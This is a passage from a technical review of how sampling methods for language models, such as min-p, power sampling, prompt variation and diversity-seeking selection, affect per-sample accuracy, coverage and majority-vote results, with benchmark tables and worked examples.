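| 3.0 | 0.9 / 0.5 / 24.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Accuracy falls much more slowly with min-p as the temperature rises. But GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 26.3% at T = 2 shows that the model still writes readable answers, but is not evidence that it still reasons well. On GSM8K, greedy decoding scored 39.4%, higher than any score in the table. Min-p therefore reduced the loss of accuracy at high temperature, but raising the temperature did not improve single-sample accuracy.

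Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate the quality and diversity of short stories by Llama 3 70B from 1 to 10. They kept 54 valid responses and concluded that min-p consistently scored higher than top-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the ratings and disagreed. They found that the original paper had left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. Its statistical test had also pooled every setting, including top-p with p = 0.1. That setting keeps so few tokens that raters gave its stories only about 2 out of 10 for diversity, which pulled down the average for top-p.

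The reanalysis used only the settings meant to produce varied stories. It ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both ratings at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the 5% level. After a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better in only one, with a higher quality score than plain sampling at T = 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran a much larger test on GSM8K, with nine models in two versions each, 31 temperatures and up to six truncation settings per rule. A rule tested with more settings has more chances to score high, so they compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings. According to Schaeffer's blog post of the same name (2025), the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models, and top-p did better on the other three. Nguyen and colleagues replied that the test had used the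 wrong prompt format for models outside the Llama family. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 models.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study, which showed much larger differences between min-p and top-p. At T = 2, quality was 6.03 with a min-p fraction of 0.05 and 1.37 with top-p at 0.95. At T = 3, it was 5.80 with a min-p fraction of 0.1 and 1.23 with top-p at 0.9. They explained that the software in the first study had applied the temperature after truncation, which makes the rules behave more alike.

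That can't be the whole explanation. Plain sampling has no truncation step, so the order shouldn't affect it, yet its quality score at T = 2 was about 7.8 in the first study and below 1.4 in the second. The second study also used full-length stories and told raters to penalise incoherence.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered that min-p clearly leads only at settings where it scores lower than it does at other settings. The second study's table gives min-p a diversity score of 7.80 at T = 2, the highest of any setting, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that the score in the published data is 5.80. If 7.80 is correct, min-p offers more diversity with some loss of quality. If the score is 5.80, min-p's best scores are 7.57 for quality and 7.10 for diversity, compared with 7.43 and 6.97 for the best alternatives, and these differences are smaller than the standard errors.

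Neither human study provides much evidence about diversity across samples. In the first, every rater saw the same three stories for each setting, so the results reflect many opinions about very few texts. In the second, raters saw one story per setting, so their diversity scores can't measure how much samples differ.

The GSM8K test is good evidence that min-p rarely improves the best single-sample accuracy, but it doesn't show whether min-p raises coverage by making higher temperatures usable. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tried 20 settings each of min-p and top-p with a majority vote on GSM8K, using only one model, Mistral 7B. Min-p gave better combinations of vote accuracy and diversity among correct solutions, with diversity measured using embeddings.

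Both sides' data suggest that min-p does less badly than top-p at very high temperatures. This matters little to someone who wants one good answer, because a lower temperature works better with any of the sampling rules.

### Avoiding repeated sequences

Truncation leaves a tree of possible texts, which branches wherever more than one token survives. Independent samples often follow the same branches again. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, proposed a method called Distinct Leaf Enumeration (DLE) that never follows the same full path twice:

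1. Write one complete solution by greedy decoding, and note every other token that survived truncation along the way.
2. For each of these unused tokens, compute the probability of the text up to and including it. Choose the token with the highest result.
3. Continue from that token by greedy decoding to the end, noting any new alternatives.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k solutions or no alternatives remain.

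Suppose a tree has only four complete texts. The first token is X (0.6) or Y (0.4). After X comes P (0.9) or Q (0.1), and after Y comes R (0.7) or S (0.3). The texts XP, YR, YS and XQ then have probabilities of 0.54, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.06. DLE starts with XP. The unused options are then Y (0.40) and XQ (0.06), so it takes Y, the more probable one, and continues to YR. The third text is YS. These three texts cover 94% of the probability, while three independent samples would cover 71% on average and contain a repeat 80% of the time.

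Li and colleagues call this share of probability "coverage", but it isn't pass@k, because it includes wrong solutions. They compared DLE with ordinary epsilon sampling at ε = 0.05. The table gives percentages for epsilon sampling and then DLE on HumanEval, the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues introduced, and on GSM8K:

| Model | HumanEval, pass@2 | HumanEval, pass@8 | GSM8K, vote of eight |
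|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.9 / 38.4 | 47.6 / 52.4 | 40.9 / 44.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.8 / 41.5 | 54.9 / 59.8 | 40.0 / 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.5 / 59.2 | 75.6 / 78.7 | 69.1 / 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 / 79.9 | 88.4 / 87.2 | 89.9 / 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.2 / 76.8 | 88.4 / 89.0 | 92.7 / 92.2 |

DLE had higher coverage for every model with two samples and for four of the five with eight. Some of these gains are small, and one HumanEval problem accounts for 0.6 points. With eight samples, the smallest model reached 48.2% using plain sampling at T = 0.6, which was better than its result with epsilon sampling. DLE's gain for that model is about four points over plain sampling, compared with five over epsilon sampling.

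With the smallest model, DLE's solutions repeated more phrases than those from epsilon sampling at thresholds below 0.3, measured by the share of distinct ten-word sequences. Yet DLE's advantage in pass@8 was greatest at low thresholds. When many tokens remain after truncation, random sampling often picks unlikely ones, which produce unusual phrases and can also make a solution wrong. DLE takes one alternative token and then continues with the most likely ones, so its solutions share more text but are more often right. Its higher coverage therefore comes partly from better individual solutions and partly from avoiding duplicate solutions.

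Avoiding repeats isn't enough. When Li and colleagues changed the method to branch at the latest possible point, coverage for the smallest model rose only from 31.1% with two samples to 31.7% with eight. The texts were all different, but they diverged too late to improve coverage much. The standard method also abandons a new branch if it matches ten consecutive tokens of an earlier one. With eight samples, 86% of the abandoned branches would have ended in the same final answer.

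The benefit for votes is less consistent. With eight samples, DLE's vote on GSM8K was slightly less accurate for three of the five models. Independent samples repeat likely solutions more often than unlikely ones, so the vote counts reflect the model's probabilities. DLE instead gives each text one vote, regardless of its probability. If XP is right in the example above and YR and YS share a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins by two votes to one, even though the right one has 54% of the probability.

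Weighting each vote by the text's probability gave no consistent improvement, possibly because the probabilities of long texts differ so much that a single text can decide the vote.

DLE can also save computation, because when solutions share an opening, the model needs to generate it only once. It saves the most with a high threshold, because branches then tend to separate later.

### Sharpening whole solutions

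Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more likely, one step at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead make likely *solutions* more likely. They raise the probability p(x) of each complete text x to a power α and rescale the results:

new probability of x = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts y. A temperature of T = 1/α does the same to each token's probability, but rescales at every step. The two methods can favour different first tokens.

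Suppose a solution can begin with token a, which has one possible ending, or token b, which has three. The solution that begins with a has probability 0.40, and each of the three that begin with b has probability 0.20.

| First token | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Whole-text power, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Low-temperature sampling favours b, because 0.60² = 0.36 is larger than 0.40² = 0.16. The power method favours a, because it squares the probability of each of b's three continuations separately, and 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12 is smaller than 0.16. The power method can therefore avoid a likely first step when the probability after it is split among several continuations.

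Computing the new probabilities directly would require adding up p(y)^α over every possible text, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du use an approximate procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. The program accepts the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new))

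where q(new) is the probability that the rewriting step produces the new text from the old one, and q(old) is the probability of the reverse. If the two are equal and the new text is half as likely as the old one, the program accepts it one time in 16 at α = 4, the value used in the experiments. It makes ten such attempts before adding the next block. The method needs no extra training and no verifier, but on competition mathematics it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

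The next table gives single-sample accuracy, in percent, for plain sampling, low-temperature sampling and power sampling:

| Model | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 / 69.0 / 74.8 | 32.9 / 51.2 / 57.3 | 27.8 / 35.3 / 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 / 62.8 / 70.6 | 32.9 / 52.4 / 62.2 | 27.8 / 30.3 / 31.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 / 47.8 / 50.8 | 21.3 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 27.3 / 29.3 / 36.4 |

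Power sampling did best in all nine cases, but a low temperature accounts for much of the gain. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the low temperature contributes 19 of the 25 points gained.

On MATH-500, power sampling improved the per-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a visible loss in coverage. Its coverage was higher than plain sampling's at small k and equal at large k. It also had higher coverage than a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning for every k above 1. But the comparison left out low-temperature sampling and gave each method the same number of samples. With the same number of tokens, plain sampling could draw about nine times as many samples as power sampling.

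Sharpening can reduce coverage. Jeong's rule from the second section applies to the power method, with each text's log-probability as its score and T = 1/α. A higher α therefore helps on questions where correct solutions have above-average log-probabilities and hurts on the others. If the model has one correct solution with probability 0.1 and one wrong solution with probability 0.3, the correct one is a third as likely as the wrong one at α = 1 and 1/81 as likely at α = 4.

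The method therefore assumes that likelier solutions are more often correct, as a later paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) explains. The assumption may hold less well on hard questions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on contest problems from the AIME, with the following single-sample accuracy in percent:

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Sampling at T = 0.6 | Power sampling |
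|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Power sampling was no better than ordinary sampling on the larger set and about as good as greedy decoding on the smaller one. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is likely because repeated text is easy to predict, so it has a high probability even when it doesn't help solve the problem.

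The same paper tested a variant that rewrites only from positions chosen by a separate classifier. With 16 samples on each of the 120 problems, per-sample accuracy was 9.8%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and coverage was 24.2%, against 30.0%. The coverage gap is seven problems, some of which could be due to chance, and the variant differs from the method Karan and Du tested. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that their finding on coverage extends to harder problems.

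Other follow-ups try to make power sampling faster. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that rewriting from a random position wastes computation, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens. Their version concentrates on positions with high next-token entropy. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many texts in parallel instead of repeatedly rewriting one. It was 7 to 40 times faster than the original procedure and at least as accurate in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Faster sampling would make it practical to draw many power samples per question, but it wouldn't help on questions where the correct solutions are the unlikely ones.

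## Can samples be made to differ on purpose?

Raising the temperature adds randomness at every token, including places where any change is a mistake. Other methods control where the variety comes from by giving each sample its own prompt or strategy, showing the model its earlier solutions before it writes the next one, or steering samples away from one another. Nearly all of these methods make samples more varied by some measure, but only some raise coverage, and the drop in per-sample accuracy ranges from 0 to 21 points.

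### A different prompt for each sample

The simplest method is to add something different to the prompt each time, such as a role to play or an idea for solving the problem. This can help when prompts have different strengths. Suppose a test has two questions. With prompt A, a sample solves the first question with probability 0.5 and never solves the second. With prompt B, it is the other way round. Per-sample accuracy is then 0.25 in every row of this table:

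| Ten samples | Chance of solving question 1 | Chance of solving question 2 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use prompt A | 0.999 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Each picks A or B at random | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Five use A, five use B | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |

Picking at random does much better than using only A because it gives both questions the same p, 0.25. The even split does slightly better than picking at random because it rules out lopsided draws, such as nine samples with A and one with B.

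Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a general version for randomly chosen prompts. They assume two things. On any question that isn't hopeless, the prompts must differ in how often they fail. And each prompt, used alone for all N samples, must miss at most 1 + ε times as many questions as the original prompt does. The miss rate with varied prompts is then at most

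(M_N − M_∞) / (1 + C_N) + D_∞

where M_N is the miss rate of N samples with the original prompt, M_∞ is the share of questions that the original prompt never solves, and D_∞ is the share that the varied prompts never solve, which is no larger than M_∞. C_N grows at least in proportion to μ²N/(1 + ε), where μ measures how much the logarithm of the failure probability varies between prompts.

Good prompts therefore have a large μ and a small ε. Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between diversity and fidelity, because the additions should change which questions the model solves without making its answers worse. The second assumption is about coverage, so the theorem holds even if per-sample accuracy falls.

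One test of the principle sampled 40 solutions per question from GPT-4o-mini with five kinds of additions to the prompt: ideas for baking recipes, loosely related ideas, ideas for solving the question, rephrasings of the question, and word-for-word repeats. Coverage was highest with ideas for solving the question. It was lower when the additions were less related to the question or closer to its wording. Recipe ideas and word-for-word repeats did not help and sometimes made results worse.

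The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage with 100 samples, in percent, depending on which model supplied the ideas:

| Source of ideas | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 73.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5 | 76.0 | 93.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.0 | 74.0 | 92.1 |
| Four models, including both of these | 87.0 | 79.0 | 95.1 |

The bottom row mixes two effects, because other models may contribute knowledge as well as variety. The second row avoids this problem, and coverage still rose by 2 to 5 points. Variety itself also seems to matter, because on HumanEval, repeating a single idea in all 100 prompts gave clearly lower coverage than using 50 or 100 different ideas. Part of the gain on MMLU-Pro may come from guessing, since it is a multiple-choice test and more varied answers include more of the options.

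All these samples used a temperature of 0.6. On HumanEval, raising the temperature did not help as much as varying the prompt. Across five temperatures from 0 to 1.4, the best result with varied problem-solving strategies was 2.6% above the best result with an unchanged prompt, or about four of the 164 problems. With ideas from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the gain was about two problems.

Only some additions to the prompt raise coverage substantially. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, varied strategies raised coverage from 82.1% to 89.9%, but varied roles ("mentor", "innovator") raised it only to 82.6%. Lines from the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" lowered coverage slightly.

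*Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) applies the idea to agents that look up information before they answer. Its method, DivInit, starts each run from a different search query. With four runs, this raised both coverage and the accuracy of the single answer that another method combined from them. Choosing the four queries from eight or more candidates worked better than writing only four and using them all.

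### Training a model to switch strategies

A model may not follow an instruction to use an unusual strategy. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) instead train models to use different strategies. They sort the training solutions by strategy, or "mode", and either train a separate model on each group or train one model on all the solutions, each with a label in front that marks its strategy. For each question, they draw the same number of samples from each model or with each label.

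Their argument for an even split is the one behind the last row of the two-prompt table. If two strategies solve a question with probabilities p₁ and p₂, one sample of each fails with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two samples that each pick a strategy at random both fail with probability (1 − p̄)², where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The second number is larger by

((p₁ − p₂) / 2)²

With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.1, the probability that both samples fail is 0.45 for the split and 0.49 for random picking. The split is never worse than random picking, and its advantage grows with the gap between the two strategies' success probabilities on that question. It can do worse than using the better strategy for both samples, which here would fail with probability 0.25, but nobody knows in advance which strategy is better.

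The first test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 10, 10, 4 and 6 make 16 as (10 × 10 − 4) ÷ 6. The training solutions came from two search programs. The depth-first program follows a line of moves to its end before backing up, and the breadth-first program tries all moves at one level before going deeper. Both discard unpromising moves, so each solves some puzzles that the other misses.

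After ordinary training on both kinds of solutions, a model used the same search for nearly all of its samples on many puzzles. Training on equal numbers of each kind reduced this imbalance but didn't raise coverage. Using a separate model for each search raised coverage with 1,024 samples by up to 8% on ordinary puzzles and up to 20% on puzzles that only one of the searches can solve. Per-sample accuracy was about the same or slightly lower.

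Using two models might help even if they don't specialise, so Wu and colleagues also split the training data at random. This sometimes helped, but never more than splitting it by search method.

For mathematics, the "strategies" were the styles of two stronger models whose solutions served as training data. On MATH-500, labels raised coverage by up to 10% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 15% for a 7B OLMo2 model. On the 2025 AIME, a 7B model trained this way needed 256 samples to match what ordinary training reached with 1,024. After further reinforcement learning, the two kinds of training gave the same per-sample accuracy on MATH-500, but mode-conditioning gave higher coverage with two or more samples.

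Most training sets have no strategy labels. Wu and colleagues grouped training examples automatically by computing how each one would change the model's parameters and clustering those with similar effects. On the two-teacher data, the clusters matched the true teachers almost perfectly (an F1 score of 98.7%). On a general mathematics set without known groups, training with the clusters raised coverage by up to 10%.

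### Markers that open different traces

A related method leaves the training process to decide which solutions belong together. Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, reserve six special markers, any of which can open a reasoning trace. Each training question comes with four traces written by stronger models. The program then repeats two steps:

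1. Compute the model's loss on each trace after each marker. (The loss is low when the model finds the trace easy to predict.) Find the pairing of traces with different markers that has the lowest total loss.
2. Train the model on those pairs.

Suppose there are two markers and two traces. Trace 1 has a loss of 1.0 after marker A and 1.2 after marker B, and trace 2 has losses of 0.9 and 1.6. Both traces have a lower loss after marker A, but each marker can be assigned to only one trace. Assigning A to trace 1 gives a total loss of 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6, while assigning it to trace 2 gives 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1, so A goes to trace 2. As training repeats such choices, each marker comes to represent a certain kind of trace.

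The table gives the per-sample accuracy, in percent, of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model after three kinds of training on traces for the same 1,000 questions:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2 | 52.0 | 32.3 |
| Markers paired with traces at random | 61.8 | 55.1 | 35.3 |
| Markers paired by lowest loss | 64.1 | 58.1 | 38.9 |

Coverage was also higher than after ordinary fine-tuning at nearly every number of samples up to 32. The ordinary model needed more attempts and a temperature of 1, which lowered its per-sample accuracy, to match that coverage on the 2025 AIME. The method therefore raised coverage without lowering accuracy, at least compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces.

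Distinct kinds of reasoning can't explain all of this gain, though. About half of it appeared with random pairing, which left the markers nearly interchangeable in accuracy and trace length. The accuracy figures in the last row are for a single marker, which Jia and colleagues chose because it had matched the widest range of traces in training. Two of the six markers led to shorter and less accurate traces, so spreading samples over all six would probably give a somewhat lower average accuracy.

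### Letting the model see its earlier solutions

A model can't deliberately avoid repeating earlier solutions unless they are in its context. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary parallel sampling with two alternatives on grade-school mathematics. In *enumeration*, the model writes several solutions in one reply. Verbalized Sampling is a variant in which the model also gives a probability for each response. In *iterative sampling*, the prompt includes the solutions so far and an instruction to write a new one.

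They aimed for five solutions per question. Each cell gives the results for parallel sampling, enumeration and iterative sampling:

| Model | Per-sample accuracy (%) | Coverage (%) | Distinct arithmetic steps (%) | Different final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91 / 90 / 87 | 95 / 91 / 90 | 33 / 56 / 60 | 1.13 / 1.04 / 1.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 / 90 / 91 | 93 / 91 / 92 | 35 / 64 / 80 | 1.06 / 1.03 / 1.03 |
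| Qwen3-14B | 94 / 92 / 73 | 96 / 94 / 83 | 32 / 57 / 59 | 1.05 / 1.05 / 1.25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 92 / 90 / 89 | 94 / 91 / 90 | 48 / 61 / 56 | 1.10 / 1.04 / 1.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89 / 73 / 87 | 94 / 79 / 92 | 31 / 65 / 62 | 1.24 / 1.19 / 1.16 |

Both alternatives to parallel sampling produced more varied arithmetic and wording for every model. But parallel sampling had the highest coverage in all five cases, and its per-sample accuracy was never lower than that of either alternative.

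With enumeration, the models chose how many solutions to write and produced only two to four usable ones on average. This partly explains its poor coverage, and it also inflates the share of distinct steps. Iterative sampling usually produced about as many usable solutions as parallel sampling, so the number of solutions doesn't explain its poor results.

The measure of arithmetic helps explain the result because it counts 240 ÷ 0.4 = 600 and 240 ÷ (2/5) = 600 as different steps, although they are the same calculation. A model that has to write something new can meet this requirement by changing the notation. For four of the five models, iterative sampling produced more varied steps but fewer different final answers than parallel sampling. The exception was Qwen3-14B, whose extra answers were mostly wrong.

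Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the same question on harder problems. They had models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer each problem up to eight times. Each new prompt included either all the model's earlier solutions or only the last one, with a request such as "Please re-answer." On the 2025 AIME and LiveCodeBench, parallel sampling did better than this sequential sampling with the same number of solutions. The researchers tested three possible reasons.

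Parallel sampling selected a majority answer or the program that passed the most tests, while the sequential method returned its last solution. Using the same selection rule for both narrowed the accuracy gap on code but did not close it. With a perfect verifier, the gap remained or grew, because the sequential samples contained a correct answer less often.

Adding earlier solutions to the prompt makes it longer, which could reduce a model's accuracy. When Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before each LiveCodeBench problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's per-sample accuracy stayed near 62%. Its accuracy with the best of eight samples was 77.8% both with 32,000 added tokens and with none.

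A model explored less when it was given its earlier solutions. It reasoned for less time and often wrote nearly the same solution again. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B made the same mistaken argument in almost the same words in its seventh and eighth solutions, and both gave 147 instead of the correct answer, 735. The average cosine similarity between Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs was 0.88 when they were sampled in parallel, 0.96 when the model was given its last program, and 0.97 when it was given all its earlier programs.

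In the most informative experiment, Gu and colleagues combined the two methods by putting a chain of earlier solutions in the prompt and then drawing several samples in parallel from that prompt. The earlier solutions improved the result with one sample, but a prompt without them did better with more samples and selection by the full set of tests. Including earlier solutions in the prompt can therefore raise per-sample accuracy but lower coverage, whereas a higher temperature tends to do the reverse.

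The researchers also looked at the model's attention, which determines how much each new token draws on each earlier one. While Qwen3-14B wrote a solution, some of its attention went to the matching places in earlier solutions, whether those solutions were right or wrong. This pattern is associated with copying, so it fits the explanation that copying causes the loss of coverage, but it doesn't prove it.

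Sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models when the feedback included errors on all the tests, even the hidden ones used to judge whether a program is correct, but real users seldom have such feedback.

One study finds sequential solutions more diverse and the other finds them less diverse, but the two used different requests and measures. Troshin and colleagues asked the model to add another solution to a list, and counted distinct phrases and steps. Gu and colleagues asked the model to answer again or improve its answer, and compared embeddings of whole solutions. A request for something new can make the wording more varied without leading the model to reconsider its answer. In both studies, parallel sampling found a right answer more often than sequential sampling.

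### Choosing a varied subset

Another approach is to draw many independent samples and keep a varied selection. One tool for this is a *determinantal point process* (DPP), a rule for drawing random sets in which similar items rarely appear together. For a set of two items, the chance of selection is proportional to

κ₁κ₂(1 − s²)

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the quality scores of the items and s is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If the items are identical, s is 1 and the set is never chosen. For larger sets, a matrix determinant takes the place of this formula.

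Suppose three solutions, A, B and C, have quality scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A and B are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.3 to both.

| Pair | κ₁κ₂ | 1 − s² | Product | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.72 | 0.0975 | 0.070 | 10% |
| A and C | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.328 | 48% |
| B and C | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.291 | 42% |

If only quality counted, A and B would be chosen 51% of the time.

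*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses this rule in a method called PoolDPP. The language model writes a pool of candidates, and the program then chooses ten of them. It can draw the set at random according to the DPP or search for the set with the largest determinant. The quality score is the probability the model gives the whole text, raised to an adjustable power, so it doesn't measure correctness.

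On grade-school mathematics, ten ordinary samples from Gemma 2 9B reached 92.5% coverage at their best temperature, while both versions of PoolDPP reached 91.5%. The PoolDPP sets were much more varied by the embedding measure, but no more likely to contain a right answer. When the program chose almost purely for variety, per-sample accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary sampling.

Coverage hardly fell, because selecting for variety removes near-copies first. If a model usually solves a question, the pool holds many similar correct solutions, and the selection can discard most of them and still keep one. Unusual solutions, which are more often wrong, replace the discarded ones. The paper also reports that the embeddings only weakly separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, so distance between embeddings is a poor guide for finding a missing correct answer.

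Checking the whole pool of answers will find at least as many right ones as checking a subset. Choosing a subset makes sense when each check takes a lot of effort or when people want to see several different answers. PoolDPP did better on ambiguous database requests, such as "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office", where either the employees or the managers could be in New York. A varied set is more useful for these requests because they have several right answers.

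*HeavySkill* (2026) found a similar lack of benefit on harder mathematics. It selected from 256 traces per problem on two contests. Choosing the most varied traces gave about the same accuracy as choosing at random, and choosing the longest gave lower accuracy than either.

### Pushing samples apart as they form

Diffusion language models fill in an answer over many steps, so a program can compare unfinished samples and make them more different before they are complete.

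*Free Lunch for Pass@k?* (Lamont, Walder and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ODD for making samples differ. At each step, ODD represents every unfinished sample as a list of each vocabulary token's highest probability at any position. It then adjusts each sample's logits to move the sample's list away from those of earlier samples in the batch. This adds about 4–6% to the running time.

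They tested it on LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 16 samples per problem. On HumanEval, the best coverage at any temperature rose from 42.7% to 51.6%. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, it rose from 83.4% to 88.6%. The strength of repulsion that worked best for the mathematics problems was eight to sixteen times the strength that suited code.

Moderate repulsion raised coverage on code without lowering per-sample accuracy, but on mathematics, accuracy fell as coverage rose. This is probably because the model's first choice is right much more often on the mathematics problems. With greedy decoding, it solved 61% of them but only 19.5% of the programming problems. Repulsion moves samples away from what the others have written, whether that is right or wrong, so it lowers accuracy more where the usual answer is right.

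ODD's benefit on mathematics disappeared with many more samples. With 640 samples per problem, drawn at five temperatures, ordinary sampling solved 198 of the 200 mathematics problems and ODD solved between 192 and 197. On code, ODD at its best strength solved 129 of the 164 problems, while ordinary sampling solved 110. ODD therefore found correct programs that ordinary sampling had missed, but on mathematics it mainly found the right answers with fewer samples.

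Helcig and Jaggi use a simpler rule. When a sample is about to fill in a position, the program lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount for every other sample that already has that token there. Suppose two tokens have logits of 5 and 4, the penalty is 2, and the temperature is zero. The first sample takes the first token. For the second sample, the logits are 3 and 4, so it takes the second token. For the third, they are 3 and 2, so it takes the first token. The samples can differ without any randomness.

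They compared this rule with ordinary sampling and with their own runs of ODD, at a temperature of 0.6 and with ten samples per question. LLaDA can fill in an answer in blocks of 32 tokens or all at once. Each cell gives ordinary sampling, ODD and the count penalty, in percent:

| Test | Per-sample accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, in blocks | 70.0 / 66.6 / 68.2 | 89.7 / 92.2 / 93.5 |
| MATH, in blocks | 30.0 / 22.8 / 27.7 | 56.8 / 54.4 / 59.9 |
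| GSM8K, all at once | 54.5 / – / 53.9 | 67.0 / – / 87.8 |
| MATH, all at once | 22.9 / – / 22.6 | 37.4 / – / 50.5 |

When the model generated its answer in blocks, the count penalty raised coverage by three to four points and lowered accuracy by about two. ODD lowered accuracy more and also lowered coverage on MATH, so its gain on easier mathematics did not carry over. When the model filled in the whole answer at once, the count penalty raised coverage by 13 to 21 points with almost no loss of accuracy. But that is a poor way to run this model on these tests, because ordinary sampling in blocks had higher per-sample accuracy on both, and higher coverage than even the penalised samples.

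Helcig and Jaggi also tested whether the penalty needs to depend on the other samples. Their control based the penalty on each sample's own probabilities instead of the other samples' tokens. They compared both penalties with ordinary sampling at a temperature that gave equally varied answers. When the model filled in answers to grade-school questions all at once, the count penalty was 7.4 points more accurate per sample than ordinary sampling, while the control was at most 1.3 points more accurate. When the model filled in the answers block by block, the count penalty's advantage shrank to about half a point.

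### When does deliberate variety raise coverage?

Making samples differ on purpose helps only if they differ in something that affects whether they succeed, such as the search method in Countdown, and differ in it more than ordinary samples already do. The results for iterative sampling and PoolDPP show that variety in wording isn't enough.

Suppose two strategies each solve a different half of the questions with probability 0.2 and never solve the other half, so each has an average accuracy of 0.1. Five samples of each strategy give a coverage of 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. Without this deliberate split, ten samples have a coverage of only 0.45 if the model always uses the same strategy, but 0.65 if it picks one of the two at random for each sample. In the second case, the split adds just 0.02, far below the limit of 0.35 for what dependence between ten samples can add.

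The average accuracy of each strategy wouldn't show this. If both strategies solved every question with probability 0.1, their averages would be the same, and dividing the samples between them would add nothing. Deciding whether a set of prompts or strategies is worth using therefore requires comparing their success rates on each question.

The experiments fit this account. Mode-conditioning helped on Countdown, where models with ordinary training tended to use one search method for all their samples of a puzzle. The count penalty helped most when LLaDA filled in answers all at once, which is also when its ordinary samples differed least. At temperature zero, where all ordinary samples are identical, ODD raised coverage by up to 22 points on code and 18 on mathematics. With the best temperature for each method, the gains were only 9 and 5 points.

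## When does wider sampling help or hurt a vote?

One right answer among a hundred samples is enough for coverage, but a majority vote succeeds only if the right answer is more common than each wrong one. Making the samples more varied can make the right answer the most common, or it can let a wrong answer overtake it.

### Why a vote settles on the modal answer

The *modal answer* is the final answer that a model gives most often to a question. Suppose each independent sample gives the modal answer with probability m and a particular other answer with a lower probability r. The modal answer's lead is its votes minus the other answer's votes.

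1. Each sample adds one to the lead with probability m, takes one away with probability r, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The average change is m − r, which is positive.
2. After n samples, the average lead is n(m − r), so it grows in proportion to n.
3. The lead also varies by chance, but its standard deviation is at most √n, which grows more slowly.
4. With enough samples, the average lead is therefore many standard deviations above zero, and the chance that the other answer has caught up approaches zero.
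5. The same is true of every other answer. There are only finitely many, so the chance that any of them has caught up also approaches zero.

This argument holds whichever answer is correct, so if the answer the model gives most often is wrong, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly be wrong too.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a minimum for the chance that a vote over n samples returns the modal answer:

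1 − (A − 1)·e^(−nγ²/2)

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the gap in probability between the modal answer and its closest rival. The true chance is usually higher. With two possible answers at 0.60 and 0.40, the formula guarantees a 95% chance after 150 samples, but about 65 are enough.

The next table shows the chance that a vote is right on a question with two possible answers:

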